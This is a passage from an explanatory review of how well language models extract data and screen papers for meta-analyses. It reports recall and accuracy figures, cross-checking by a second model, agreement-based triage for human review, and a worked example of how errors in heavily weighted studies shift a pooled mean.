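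The scoring was more lenient than Tan and D'Souza's because it did not penalise extra records. GPT-5.5 returned 2.7 unwanted records for every expected one, so somebody still had to pick out the roughly one in four that were relevant. When the models had to find the literature themselves, the best, Claude Opus 4.8, recovered only 54% of the reference articles on average.

Smaller open-weight models remain less reliable. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, had six of them extract data from 90 papers about growing two crops together. The best approach, a single direct prompt, had an average F1 of 0.58 even with credit for partly correct answers, and more elaborate systems of agents generally did worse. The researchers then repeated a published analysis with the extracted data. With direct prompting, all six models reproduced the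 direction of the main effect, but most did not reproduce its size.

Vaccaro and colleagues, who extracted data with GPT-6 Astra, report the best published result. A second model, Claude Fable 5.1, rechecked the effects from 30 papers and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. This is a large improvement, but finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with extraction errors in up to about 10% of all papers, and two models can make the same mistake. Deciding which papers to include is now less reliable than copying numbers. The checking model agreed with 83% of the inclusion decisions made after reading the full text, and disagreed only when it could not access the paper.

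Human reviewers can be wrong too. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) suggests that when two models agree with each other but differ from the human record, the human record may be inconsistent. Romanov and colleagues used disagreement between model answers to decide what people should check. On yes-or-no questions about how papers reported their methods, an answer that a model gave in all five runs matched the reviewers' answer 93% of the time, compared with 65% for an answer it gave in four of the five. A vote among five different models also matched the reviewers more often than a vote among five runs of one model.

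People should also check the papers with the most weight, because a small error in one of them can change the mean more than a large error in another paper. In the example with three papers, recording the first gain as −2 instead of 2 would lower the fixed-effect mean from 3.6 to 0.6, while recording the third as −12 instead of 12 would lower it only to 1.6.
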